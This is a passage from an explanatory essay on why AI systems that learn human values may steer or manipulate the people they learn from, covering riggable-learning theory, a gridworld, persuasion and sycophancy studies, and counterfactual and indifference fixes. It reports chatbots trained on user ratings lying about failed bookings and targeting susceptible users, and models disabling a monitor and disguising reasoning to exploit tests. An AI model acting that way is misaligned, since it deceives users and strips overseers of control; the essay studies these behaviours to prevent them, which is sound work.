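| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | "Banker" | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | "Doctor" | 1 |

Asking the father scores one point more than asking the mother, whether the child will become a banker or a doctor. The child still asks the mother, because her answer means the child is scored by the column with the higher scores.

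Shah's student faces the same choice. She expects her teacher to make the project due this week, so she asks whether it is due next week or the week after, and the teacher says next week. Suppose starting work today would be best whatever the deadline. If she spends today arranging the conversation instead, she wastes a day under any deadline, but she also gets a deadline that is easier to meet.

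Armstrong and colleagues prove that an AI with an unriggable process never chooses such a policy, and that any riggable process can be relabelled so that the AI does choose one. Relabelling keeps the rule that links histories to verdicts but changes what each verdict rewards. The proof takes two actions that lead to different expected verdicts and assigns rewards in the pattern of the table above, so that one action scores a point less under every candidate but brings about the verdict that gives higher rewards.

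The theorem shows that a riggable process itself offers no protection against harm, so safety depends on what the candidate reward functions happen to be. A riggable process can still be harmless. If both careers paid the same, for example, the child would have no reason to favour either parent. But designers who don't yet know what a person values can't count on the candidate reward functions being harmless.

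The word "certainty" matters because a sensible learner will sometimes accept a loss that is only likely. *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gives the example of an AI that can either do nothing or find out which of two reward functions is correct and then serve it. Suppose each is equally likely to be correct, and serving one adds 1 to it and takes 2 from the other. Finding out is the right choice, because whichever function turns out to be correct gains 1. Yet doing nothing looks better for both functions, because each loses 0.5 when averaged over the two possible findings.

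### The gridworld experiment

Armstrong and colleagues also tested the child's problem in a small simulation, in which a robot moves around a grid of twelve squares. Money lies one step north of where the robot starts and a stethoscope one step south, while the father is one step west and the mother two steps east. The robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching the money if it should be a banker, and a reward of 1 for reaching the stethoscope if it should be a doctor. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. If the robot asks neither parent, it keeps giving the two careers equal weight.

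The robots learned by trial and error using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. The researchers compared an ordinary robot, which accepts the first parent's answer, with a counterfactual one, which takes the right career to be whatever the mother would have said if the robot had gone straight to her. They treated the mother's answer as the truth. A later section describes the counterfactual method.

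| What the parents would say | What the ordinary robot does | Score by its own verdict | True score | Other robot's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
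| The same as each other, either equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary robot asks a pointless question. It acts as if it knew the mother's answer, but it can't count itself a banker until she gives it, so it takes five steps to reach money that was one step away. Going straight to the money would have been 0.4 better whichever career was right, so this is a sure loss of the kind the theorem describes.

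In the second row, the robot chooses not to ask either parent. Both would tell it to become a doctor, and it could then earn at most 0.7. By staying undecided, it can value the money at 5, half of 10, and expect 4.9 after losing 0.1 for the step. It should have become a doctor, so the money is actually worth nothing and its true reward is -0.1.

In the third row, the robot asks the father because he is closer. The parents disagree half the time, and the robot then ends up with the wrong object and a score of −0.3. This result depends on treating the mother as the authority. If the father's opinion were just as good, the robot would have saved two steps and lost nothing. The first two rows are better evidence of a flaw, since the robot does badly in them on any reasonable view of which parent to trust.

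The experiment illustrates the proofs on a problem that the researchers built to fit them. It doesn't show how often larger systems would face such a problem.

### Do assistance games have this flaw?

Assistance games seem to avoid rigging, because the person's reward function is fixed before play begins and the assistant can only discover it. Laidlaw and colleagues say the games remove the incentives for deceptive behaviour found in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

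Armstrong (2016) argued in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* that an AI can still gain by steering what it learns in assistance games, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. These games assume that the person knows the reward function, but specify little about how her behaviour relates to it. If the AI assumes that she is perfectly rational, and can predict and manipulate what she does, it could force her to confirm, in words or actions, whichever reward function is easiest to maximise. Giving the AI concepts such as "bias" wouldn't help, because it could interpret them to support whichever conclusion benefited it.

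Two other AI safety researchers, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, disputed this in the comments. Taylor imagined an AI that thinks a woman has a 40 percent chance of liking heroin. Giving it to her is worth 5 if she likes it and −5 if she doesn't. The AI assumes she will report her taste correctly 80 percent of the time, whether or not it has given her the drug. In reality, anyone given heroin will say she wants it. The AI's choice depends on how it combines its predictions with its interpretation of her answer.

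| The AI's model | Predicted chance that she says she likes it | Its belief that she likes it if she says so | Expected score for giving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, which overlooks the drug's effect on her answer | 44% | 73% | −1 |
| One model, which includes that effect | 100% | 40% | −1 |
| One model to predict her answer and another to interpret it | 100% | 73% | +2.3 |

An AI with a single model doesn't give her heroin to get a better answer. Either it doesn't realise that the drug will change what she says, or it does and so learns nothing from her answer. Only the AI in the last row expects both to cause her answer and to be convinced by it. Taylor suggested that Armstrong had this design in mind, and objected that nobody had proposed it as a way to learn values.

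Christiano argued more generally that if a person's values are fixed before the AI first acts, and the AI updates on her behaviour by Bayes' rule, its expected conclusion about those values can't depend on what it does. Manipulation appears only if designers tell the AI directly what to conclude from each observation, or if they describe her values as a result of the AI's actions. He thought neither approach was natural.

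Armstrong replied that the two models need not conflict. If the AI assumes that the woman is always rational, and correctly predicts that she will ask for more heroin after someone forces it on her, it can conclude that she likes heroin whenever someone has forced it on her. That preference fits everything she does and doesn't change when the AI acts, so the AI isn't rigging anything in the sense of the later theory. But it reached a terrible conclusion about her before it acted, and the result for her is the same as if it had rigged its learning.

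The disagreement resurfaced in 2020, when Shah described a robot that follows the rule "if Alice eats an apple, infer that she likes apples". Because apples are easier for the robot to grip than bananas, with enough training it would throw the bananas away, watch her eat an apple, and serve her apples from then on. In Shah's view, the problem is that training changes the robot's actions but not its rule for drawing conclusions, so the robot learns to trick the rule. An assistance game instead scores the robot by what Alice actually likes, averaged over the robot's initial beliefs, so throwing away the bananas would only deprive it of information. Shah added that bad things can still happen if those initial beliefs or the rule for updating them are wrong.

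*Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* answers that any such updating needs assumptions about how preferences relate to behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann's proof also shows. *Is CIRL a promising agenda* adds that nobody has a satisfactory model of that relationship, and Christiano doubted that anyone could build one.

Taylor, Christiano and Shah seem to be right that an AI that perfectly plays an assistance game, as defined, has no reason to rig its own conclusions. Armstrong seems to be right that this offers less protection than it appears to, since an AI with a bad model of people can harm them without rigging anything. In an even simpler example, from a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, an AI is certain from the start that its reward is the amount its teacher smiles. Nothing can change that belief, so the learning process is uninfluenceable,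 but the AI still has a strong reason to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling.

The games also barely account for a person who really does change her mind. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let her preferences differ from one round to the next, but they prove fundamental limits to learning the best assistance in what they call the adaptive setting. In this branch of machine learning, "adaptive" usually means that what comes next can depend on what the learner has already done. That would include an assistant whose advice shapes what its user wants later.

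### What the theory assumes

The theory concerns an AI that judges its plans by its final estimate of the reward function. In a comment on *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, Shah suggested that an AI could instead choose each action by its current estimate, and update that estimate only after seeing the result. In the holiday example, this would remove the AI's reason to ask a leading question. It would still use its original 60 percent, so it would value holiday A at 6.8 both before and after the woman's answer.

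But it would also lose its reason to ask an honest question. An honest answer would lead it to book B 40 percent of the time, and by its current estimate B is worth only 5.4. Asking would then be worth 0.6 × 6.8 + 0.4 × 5.4 = 6.24, which is less than the 6.8 it expects from booking A at once. The same problem arises in the naive version of cake or death. Such an AI could still learn if the timing of its questions didn't depend on its own score, for instance if its designers set a fixed schedule.

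To steer what it learns, the AI must also act while it is still learning. An article on Arbital, a reference site, explains that designers may not want to separate learning from acting, because they would like an AI to question its users when it is uncertain and tell them what it doesn't understand, both of which require it to act.

Designers may also want to correct the AI as it works. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, because the AI's behaviour can affect whether and how they modify it. To avoid this, designers would have to decide a great deal in advance, including exactly what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

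Finally, the theory assumes that the AI knows how its actions affect what it will observe and conclude. An AI that couldn't tell a leading question from an honest one would have no reason to prefer either. But the gridworld robots had no understanding of people, and learned by trying different routes many times and keeping the ones that scored well. A system could learn to ask leading questions in the same way if its training repeatedly rewarded the answers they produced, even if it never represented the person as someone it could influence.

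## What trained systems do with knowledge of their users

The leading question about holidays and the gridworld robots show how an AI could gain by steering people, but both are invented cases. For a real system to do this, three things have to be present: knowledge of the person, the ability to change her mind, and either training that rewards steering her or an instruction to do it. An AI can know a person well without being able to change her mind, or be good at changing minds without knowing anything about her in particular. Even an AI with both may not use them to steer her without that reward or instruction.

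### Steering choices in simple games

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) showed that a system can steer people's next choices by using a model of how they choose. The researchers trained a neural network on people's choices in simple games until it could predict what a player would do. They then trained a second system, the adversary, to push those predicted choices towards a target they had picked, and tested it on real people.

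In one game, players chose repeatedly between options that sometimes gave a reward. Before each choice, the adversary could set the rewards based on what the player had done so far. The other two games tested whether people could hold back a response and how they dealt with a partner. The adversary moved people's behaviour towards its target in all three games.

This adversary had a model of its players, controlled what happened to them, and was rewarded in training for steering them. But someone who presses a button more often because it has brought rewards may not have changed her values. The games also gave people only a few possible moves, so their behavior was much easier to predict than it would be in a conversation.

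### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

Companies have mostly trained chatbots on ratings from paid annotators, but ratings from users, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button, cost nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from such ratings. Their training worked as follows:

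1. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training.
2. The model held conversations of one or two exchanges with simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated its replies.
3. The researchers trained the model to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones.
4. They repeated the cycle with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

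The conversations covered four kinds of use.

| Use | What the simulated users rated highly | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim that it had succeeded |
| Deciding whether to try something harmful | The conversation after they had tried it and enjoyed it | Leave out the risks |
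| Asking about politics | Agreement | Agree even with extreme views |

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. Similar ones appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times as large.

Most people who talk through a drug problem would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version of their experiment in which only 2 percent of the simulated users did. Background details suggested that these users were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and that the rest were independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and to give everyone else proper advice. It still learned to target the susceptible users when the details didn't describe them as gullible.

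Such targeting increases user approval. Suppose a reply scores 1 if the user approves of it and 0 if not. A model that gives everyone good advice scores 0.98 on average, and one that encourages everyone scores 0.02. A model that encourages only the susceptible users and gives everyone else good advice scores 1. The extra 0.02 is small, but the model can get it only by treating the susceptible users differently, and training kept pushing it to do so.

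A model can learn to tailor its tricks to a kind of person only if it knows something about the people it talks to. It usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. But users reveal things about themselves as they talk, which lets the model learn tricks that work on people like them.

Williams and colleagues tried two main fixes. The first was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. Even when this made up 75 percent of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful replies. But it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could mislead a developer into thinking the problem was gone. Those tests were also poor at finding the problem in the first place. The model that targeted 2 percent of users scored the same on tests of flattery and toxicity as it had before training.

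The second fix used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested was best in every case. In the booking conversations, the filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather. This is harder to detect because a sensible assistant might say the same thing.

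The researchers also let one of the trained models write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. This suggests that a developer could read the reasoning and be reassured about harmful advice. It doesn't establish what the model was aiming at, because written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produces an answer.

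The study shows that this kind of training can produce targeting if a few users reward harmful replies. It had no real users, so it doesn't show how many of them reward such replies. The model wasn't a value learner, since nobody asked it to work out what users wanted. It was closer to Dewey's machine that tricks its owner into saying "friendly", because it was rewarded for the approval itself.

### Does personal information make an AI more persuasive?

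In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people took part in ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

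When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with her opponent were 81.2 percent higher than when the opponent was a human without them. When one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 about 64 percent of the time. Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9 percent, which was not statistically significant. Human debaters were not detectably more persuasive when they had the same facts.

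The 81.2 percent figure combines the effect of using GPT-4 with the effect of giving it personal information. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the information isolates the second effect. The odds were 48.7 percent higher with it, and Salvi and colleagues originally reported this difference as significant. In September 2026, they published an *Author Correction* saying that they had made a calculation error and the difference was not significant. The plausible range runs from a 2.9 percent reduction in the odds to a 127.6 percent increase, so the experiment doesn't show whether personal information helped a great deal or not at all.

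In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers tested three ways of using personal information: putting the participant's opinion and reasons for it in the model's instructions, training models on conversations labelled with personal details, and using such details to select the most persuasive replies. The benefit was small, with no method adding more than one point to the shift in agreement.

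| Change | Points added to the persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Personal information, average of all methods | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Selecting replies for persuasiveness, open models | 2.32 |
| Selecting replies for persuasiveness, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |

The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn, the system generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This made a small open model about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. The gain was much smaller for commercial models, not far above the gain from personal information, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

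Models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with checkable claims. But when researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. The errors seem to have been a side effect rather than the cause of its persuasiveness, since telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained between 36 and 42 percent of the original shift in their views.

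### Why the findings on personal information differ

After the correction, the two studies no longer contradict each other, because a small benefit falls well within Salvi and colleagues' plausible range. If the benefit really was larger in their debates, the format may explain why. They told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which left little room for facts, and choosing the right argument for a person may matter more when there is room for only one.

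Using personal information can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for charitable donations and found that personalised messages raised more money than general ones in one of its two studies. Messages written for the wrong kind of person did worse than general ones in both studies. Suppose a well-matched message adds 2 points and a badly matched one removes 3. If the AI judges people correctly 70 percent of the time, the average gain is only 0.5 points, even though many individuals move by much more.

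In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) say that their earlier experiment, which found no benefit from tailoring messages to demographic details, should count as a lower limit on that benefit because it tested only one model and one way of prompting it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, argues that a system with personal information can do everything a system without it can do, and more, so researchers should ask which uses of the information work, and how well.

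Personal information may have mattered much more to Williams and colleagues' chatbot than it does in political conversations because their simulated users reacted in opposite ways to the same reply, so the chatbot had to know whom it was talking to. In political conversations, a reply full of facts seems to work on most people, so knowing the individual adds little. A value learner may face both situations. Almost anyone might say yes to a question about longing for peace, but a thought experiment about old age could push two daughters in opposite directions.

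In these persuasion experiments, the models argued for a position because the researchers told them to. The same is true of Akbulut and colleagues' study of harmful manipulation, which also tested Gemini 3 Pro with and without instructions to use manipulative tactics. The instructions did not make the model significantly more persuasive on public policy, but in conversations about investments, it strengthened people's existing leanings more often with them than without them. On health supplements, the instructions also made it better at reversing people's preferences. Without them, it strengthened people's preferences less often than a set of written cards did.

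Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. An AI's ability to influence people therefore depends on the subject and the audience. A developer can't assume that a model that failed to sway British voters would also fail to sway an Indian patient.

### Flattery and long memory

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters a user who needs correcting. Flattery can affect what an AI learns about a user even if the AI has no plan to change the user's mind. Suppose the woman choosing a care home remarks that her brother never helps, and her assistant saves this and repeats it sympathetically for weeks. She may come to believe it more firmly, and what she says later will then confirm the assistant's record.

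Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how much personal context increases flattery. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages from 953 invented users, with each message designed to get a model to agree when it shouldn't. Putting a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. An earlier personal conversation also raised the rate, even if it came from a different user, while a long analytical text slightly lowered it. So some of the effect comes from personal talk in general rather than from knowing the particular user.

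Longer-term memory seems to have a similar effect. *PersistBench* (2026) compared five models with and without stored memories on 200 test cases. Removing the memories substantially reduced flattery, but the models still failed about 30 percent of the time. Some of these failures may be scoring errors, because the judging model had access to the memories and may have scored a coincidence as flattery. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that memory systems, which extract selected facts from past conversations, cause more flattery than giving a model the conversations themselves. Much of the increase came from the extraction step, possibly because a summary such as "prefers care homes" leaves out the doubts she expressed at the time.

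Not every model behaves this way. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles did not increase agreement in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because the model was bad at building them, and that information about users did not increase agreement in GPT 5.1.

A common theory is that AI systems learn to flatter in training because people reward answers that agree with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only weak support for this in three large collections of human ratings. In one, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5 percent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 percent of the time, with ties making up the rest. In another, the two figures were almost equal. Much of the preference for agreement also appeared in cases where the user was right. But when users made false claims about morals and relationships, raters in one collection favoured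 the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while those in another slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

Automated training can add to the problem. Developers often have a language model score answers against a written standard. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values that seemed likely to encourage flattery, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and trained a small model against standards that either stressed or played down each one. Stressing them raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points. Values picked at random sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it, so mentioning something pleasant in a standard isn't enough to produce flattery.

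These tests measured what models said to invented users. They don't show whether a real person's views would change after months of agreement.

### Changes over days and weeks

Two longer experiments followed real users. In Shi, Fang and colleagues' *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a study that included a trial conducted with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned each person to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, to talk to about personal issues.

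| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Across all three groups, the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent. Because the researchers assigned topics at random, the differences between groups are good evidence that personal conversations caused the shift. But of the 2,539 people who enrolled, those who kept up the daily conversations may have been unusually receptive. The study also recorded what people said they would choose, not whom they talked to.

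Shi and colleagues then analyzed the conversations and found that people whose chatbot more often validated their feelings or expressed affection were more likely to prefer AI at the end, even after controlling for their earlier preference. How often the chatbot asked for personal information did not predict this preference. This is mildly encouraging for an AI that has to ask people about themselves, because it suggests that warmth matters more than questions. But this is only a correlation, and people who were growing attached to the chatbot may have prompted it to be warmer.

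The trial doesn't separate the effect of being known from the effect of regular use. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate them. For five days, 992 people asked a chatbot for advice on relationships. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third's knew nothing about them. People's views of the chatbot's competence, usefulness and closeness to them changed mainly with repeated use, whether or not it knew anything about them. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information, and the summaries and the profile had different effects. An assistant could therefore become more influential over a week mostly because its user had got used to it.

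Neither study shows that a company trained its chatbot to produce these changes. But a preference for talking to AI leads to more use, so a company that trained its chatbot to increase use would reward whatever strengthens that preference.

### Whether a conversation changes the values an AI records

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) ran the closest test of this in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They had 200 American adults advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner wants to stay. After writing each piece of advice, participants filled in part of a standard questionnaire about their own values.

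Everyone handled the first and third dilemmas alone. Three quarters of them discussed the second with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to act as a "thinking partner", without recommending anything or arguing for any value. The rest read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

Before the conversations, participants gave slightly more weight to social values, such as tradition and concern for others, than to personal ones, such as ambition and independence. Afterwards, those who had talked to a model gave slightly more weight to personal values. Compared with the group that only read, they moved 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point questionnaire scale, a small to medium effect. Most of the change was in how much they valued success and power. All three models moved people in roughly the same direction, and how much people liked the model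 didn't predict how far they moved.

By the third dilemma, the difference had disappeared, which suggests the conversation changed which values were on people's minds, not what they lastingly cared about. But an AI that asks about a person's values at the end of a conversation may still record a temporary shift that it caused, and use that record for months. It would have no reason to suspect this, since nobody had told it to persuade the person and she hadn't noticed any pressure.

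The conversations took a few minutes longer than the reading, so extra time spent thinking may account for some of the difference. They were also about someone else's dilemma and, unlike an interview, didn't try to draw out the participant's values. Li and colleagues found no overall shift after their five-minute interviews with GPT-4, but they compared answers about narrow matters such as email addresses, not broad priorities.

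In a direct test, researchers would measure people's values with a separate questionnaire, randomly assign some of them to an AI interview, and measure everyone again the same day and several weeks later. If the interviewed group's values had shifted, researchers could check whether the AI's record matched the values people held before the interview, just after it, or weeks later. They could repeat the test with an interviewer trained to score well on satisfying the values it records, to see whether that training makes the shift larger.

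## Ways to remove the reason to steer

An AI has a reason to steer a person only if steering raises its score. Researchers have therefore tried to design scores that steering cannot raise. A causal diagram of the holiday example shows where they can intervene. It has three nodes:

$$\text{question} \rightarrow \text{person} \rightarrow \text{score}$$

In the care-home interview, the AI's question can affect what the woman says or wants, and her answer affects the AI's score. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how to read diagrams that show such effects as arrows. An AI can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from the AI's choices to its score. What the woman says or wants lies on such a path, so the AI may gain by changing it. The diagram doesn't establish that it will gain,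 because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible.

Designers could remove the AI's reason to steer the person by deleting the arrow from her to the score, but then the AI would also have no reason to care what she wants. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the general point that deleting everything that feeds the score reliably makes an AI indifferent, but also useless. The proposals below try to remove the gain from steering while keeping the AI useful.

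### Serving the answer she would have given

Suppose an AI must maximise whatever reward function it finds in an envelope. If someone wrote the function an hour ago, the AI can't change it. If someone will write it an hour from now, the AI can write its own first. Armstrong and colleagues suggest telling the AI to maximise the function that the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had turned the AI on. The AI can still write in the envelope, but it can't learn from its own message what someone else would have written.

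This is counterfactual learning. Designers choose a default policy π, which is a fixed way of behaving, and the AI serves the verdict that its learning process would have reached under that policy. In an environment μ, the probability that reward function R is correct becomes

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$$

Here h<sub>n</sub> is a complete history and ρ is the original learning process. The AI's actual actions don't appear on the right-hand side, so they can't shift the verdict. The AI can only gather evidence about which environment it is in. This method makes any learning process uninfluenceable, and the better robot in the gridworld used it to learn.

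In the holiday example, the default policy might be to ask the woman plainly whether she likes quiet or company. If the AI asks a leading question instead and she says yes, it has learned nothing about how she would have answered the plain question.

The default policy doesn't have to be a good way to behave, because the AI only has to predict its result. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives the example of a robot at a concert where half the guests are old enough to drink. At the door, the robot can give a guest a wristband, refuse to give one, or check the guest's ID, which loses it 1 point. If it judges by looks, it is right two times in three. Staff later check one guest in a hundred, and the robot loses 1 point if they find it guessed wrong. The robot then works at the bar, where it gains 1 point for serving a guest with a wristband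 and loses 1 for serving a guest without one.

If the robot judges age by looks at the door, it can expect about 0.50 points per guest over the evening. If it gives everyone a wristband, it can expect 0.99, so it does that. To prevent this, the designers can make the bar reward depend on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are old enough. Checking every ID would lose it a point per guest, but it only has to estimate what the checks would have shown.

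Preferences are harder to estimate than ages because a question can change what someone wants, whereas a wristband doesn't change anyone's age. Once the woman has heard a leading question, the AI can't observe how she would have answered without it, so it has to rely on a model of her, which may be wrong.

The AI may also ignore real changes of mind. Suppose the woman goes on the quiet holiday, hates it and says so. Under a default policy of asking her once beforehand, she would have said "quiet", so the AI books another quiet holiday. The designers could add a follow-up question to the default policy, but they would have to foresee the need for it. Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, considers instead using what a person would conclude with unlimited time to reflect in good conditions. That would leave room for her to learn, but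 Byrnes doesn't know how to train an AI to aim for it.

### Compensating the AI for a change of values

Another approach, called indifference, leaves the arrows in place and cancels the gain. Suppose the AI currently assumes that the woman likes quiet and expects to score 10. If she tells it that she prefers company, it can score at most 9, so it has a reason to stop her from saying so. Designers can remove that reason by giving it 1 extra point when it changes its assumption. If the new preference were easier to satisfy and offered 12 points, they would take away 2. The compensation is

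$$C = V_{\text{old}} - V_{\text{new}}$$

where V<sub>old</sub> is what the AI would have expected to score if its values had stayed the same, and V<sub>new</sub> is what it expects to score under the new ones. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that such an AI does the best it can by its old values until the change, and by its new values afterwards. At the concert, the compensation would cancel whatever the robot could gain at the bar from extra wristbands, so at the door it would go by looks.

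Indifference has several costs:

- The AI ignores changes that it knows are coming. If it expects the woman to ask for company tomorrow, it may still book a quiet holiday today that she can't cancel.
- It has no reason to ask her anything, so designers have to arrange the questions separately.
- It doesn't care who changes its values, provided the change comes through the approved channel. Someone has to guard that channel.
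- The compensation is fragile. An AI that deleted it from its own program would expect neither to gain nor to lose. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest letting the AI keep a small share of the new score, which would make the arrangement more stable.

They also describe a method that scores the robot's drinks only for guests whose ID the staff have checked. Since the robot can't tell in advance which guests those will be, it does best by treating everyone honestly. An assistant's designers could copy this by having an independent interviewer question a random sample of users, and scoring the assistant only on them. The interviews would have to come first, though, or the assistant might change what those users want before anyone recorded it.

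*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) tests a related design for AI systems that might resist correction. The AI can refuse any update to its goal without penalty. Its designers score each action by what it would have achieved if the AI had refused updates, and add a small bonus if the AI chooses to accept them. The AI gets this bonus whether or not an update arrives, so it has no reason to block updates or to provoke them. In a gridworld, agents trained this way usually disabled an unauthorised shutdown signal and accepted the authorised one, whereas agents trained in four other ways almost never did.

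In a 2026 revision, Hudson also tried the design on three language models (Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo). The models were given coding tasks they could pass only by exploiting the tests. Hudson told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it caught them planning an exploit. When Hudson also told them they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 percent of the time. When Hudson restated their goal according to the new design, that rate fell to 1 percent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17 percent to 0.1 percent.

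The models still tried to exploit the tests 92 percent of the time, so they accepted correction without pursuing a better goal. Hudson also put the design in the instructions, so the experiment shows that models can follow it when told to, but not that training would make the behavior last. A model that leaves its monitor running might still ask a user leading questions, which the experiment didn't test.

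### Five designs in one game

Everitt and colleagues compare several designs in a game where a robot pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the robot's first reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user corrects the mistake if the robot passes by. The robot can also step on squares that change its reward function directly.

| What the robot maximises | What it does |
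|---|---|
| Whatever reward it receives | Changes its reward function to reward both, then collects both |
| Its present reward function, taking future changes into account | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Its present reward function, as if it would never change | Neither avoids the user nor touches the squares, and ends up collecting diamonds |
| What the user really wants, inferred from evidence | Goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |
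| The reward function it would have had if it had gone to the user and stayed there | Predicts that this function rewards diamonds, and collects them |

The robot that treats its present reward function as permanent does well here, but it has no reason to look for the user, who corrects it only because it happens to pass by. In the holiday example, this kind of AI had no reason to ask even an honest question.

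The robot that infers what the user wants does look to the user for information, much like the assistant in an assistance game. But its designers must tell it how to interpret the user's behaviour, and it can't discover from its own data that their instructions were wrong. It will ignore a correction if it wrongly concludes that the correction carries no information.

The diagrams show that in the last two designs, the robot's only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative. Everitt and colleagues point out that such a robot might still forcefully interrogate a person to learn more about her preferences. They suggest also making the robot indifferent to changes in its learning process, so that its users can replace the process if it causes trouble.

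### Ignoring gains that run through the person

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, let an AI go on acting in the world but stop it from profiting by changing certain parts of it. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example. The AI then scores each action a as

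$$\mathbb{E}\left[U(a, Z_{\bar{a}})\right]$$

Here U is the ordinary score, and Z<sub>ā</sub> is the state the delicate part would have been in if the AI had taken a default action ā. The AI counts everything its action achieves except what it achieves by changing Z.

In one example, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1 point and the short way is worth 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the robot could push them into a river. An ordinary robot pushes the person in. A robot with a path-specific objective values the short way as if the person were still standing there, so it takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short way, because it responds to changes that it didn't make for its own benefit.

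A comment on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) applies the idea to a website that suggests five posts in a row to get as many clicks as possible. A user has a 50 percent chance of clicking on each cat post, and leaves if she doesn't click. She has only a 40 percent chance of clicking on a first panda post, but reading it makes her so fond of pandas that she clicks on every panda post after it.

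| The site suggests | Expected clicks, counting her new fondness | Expected clicks, ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 2.00 | 0.66 |

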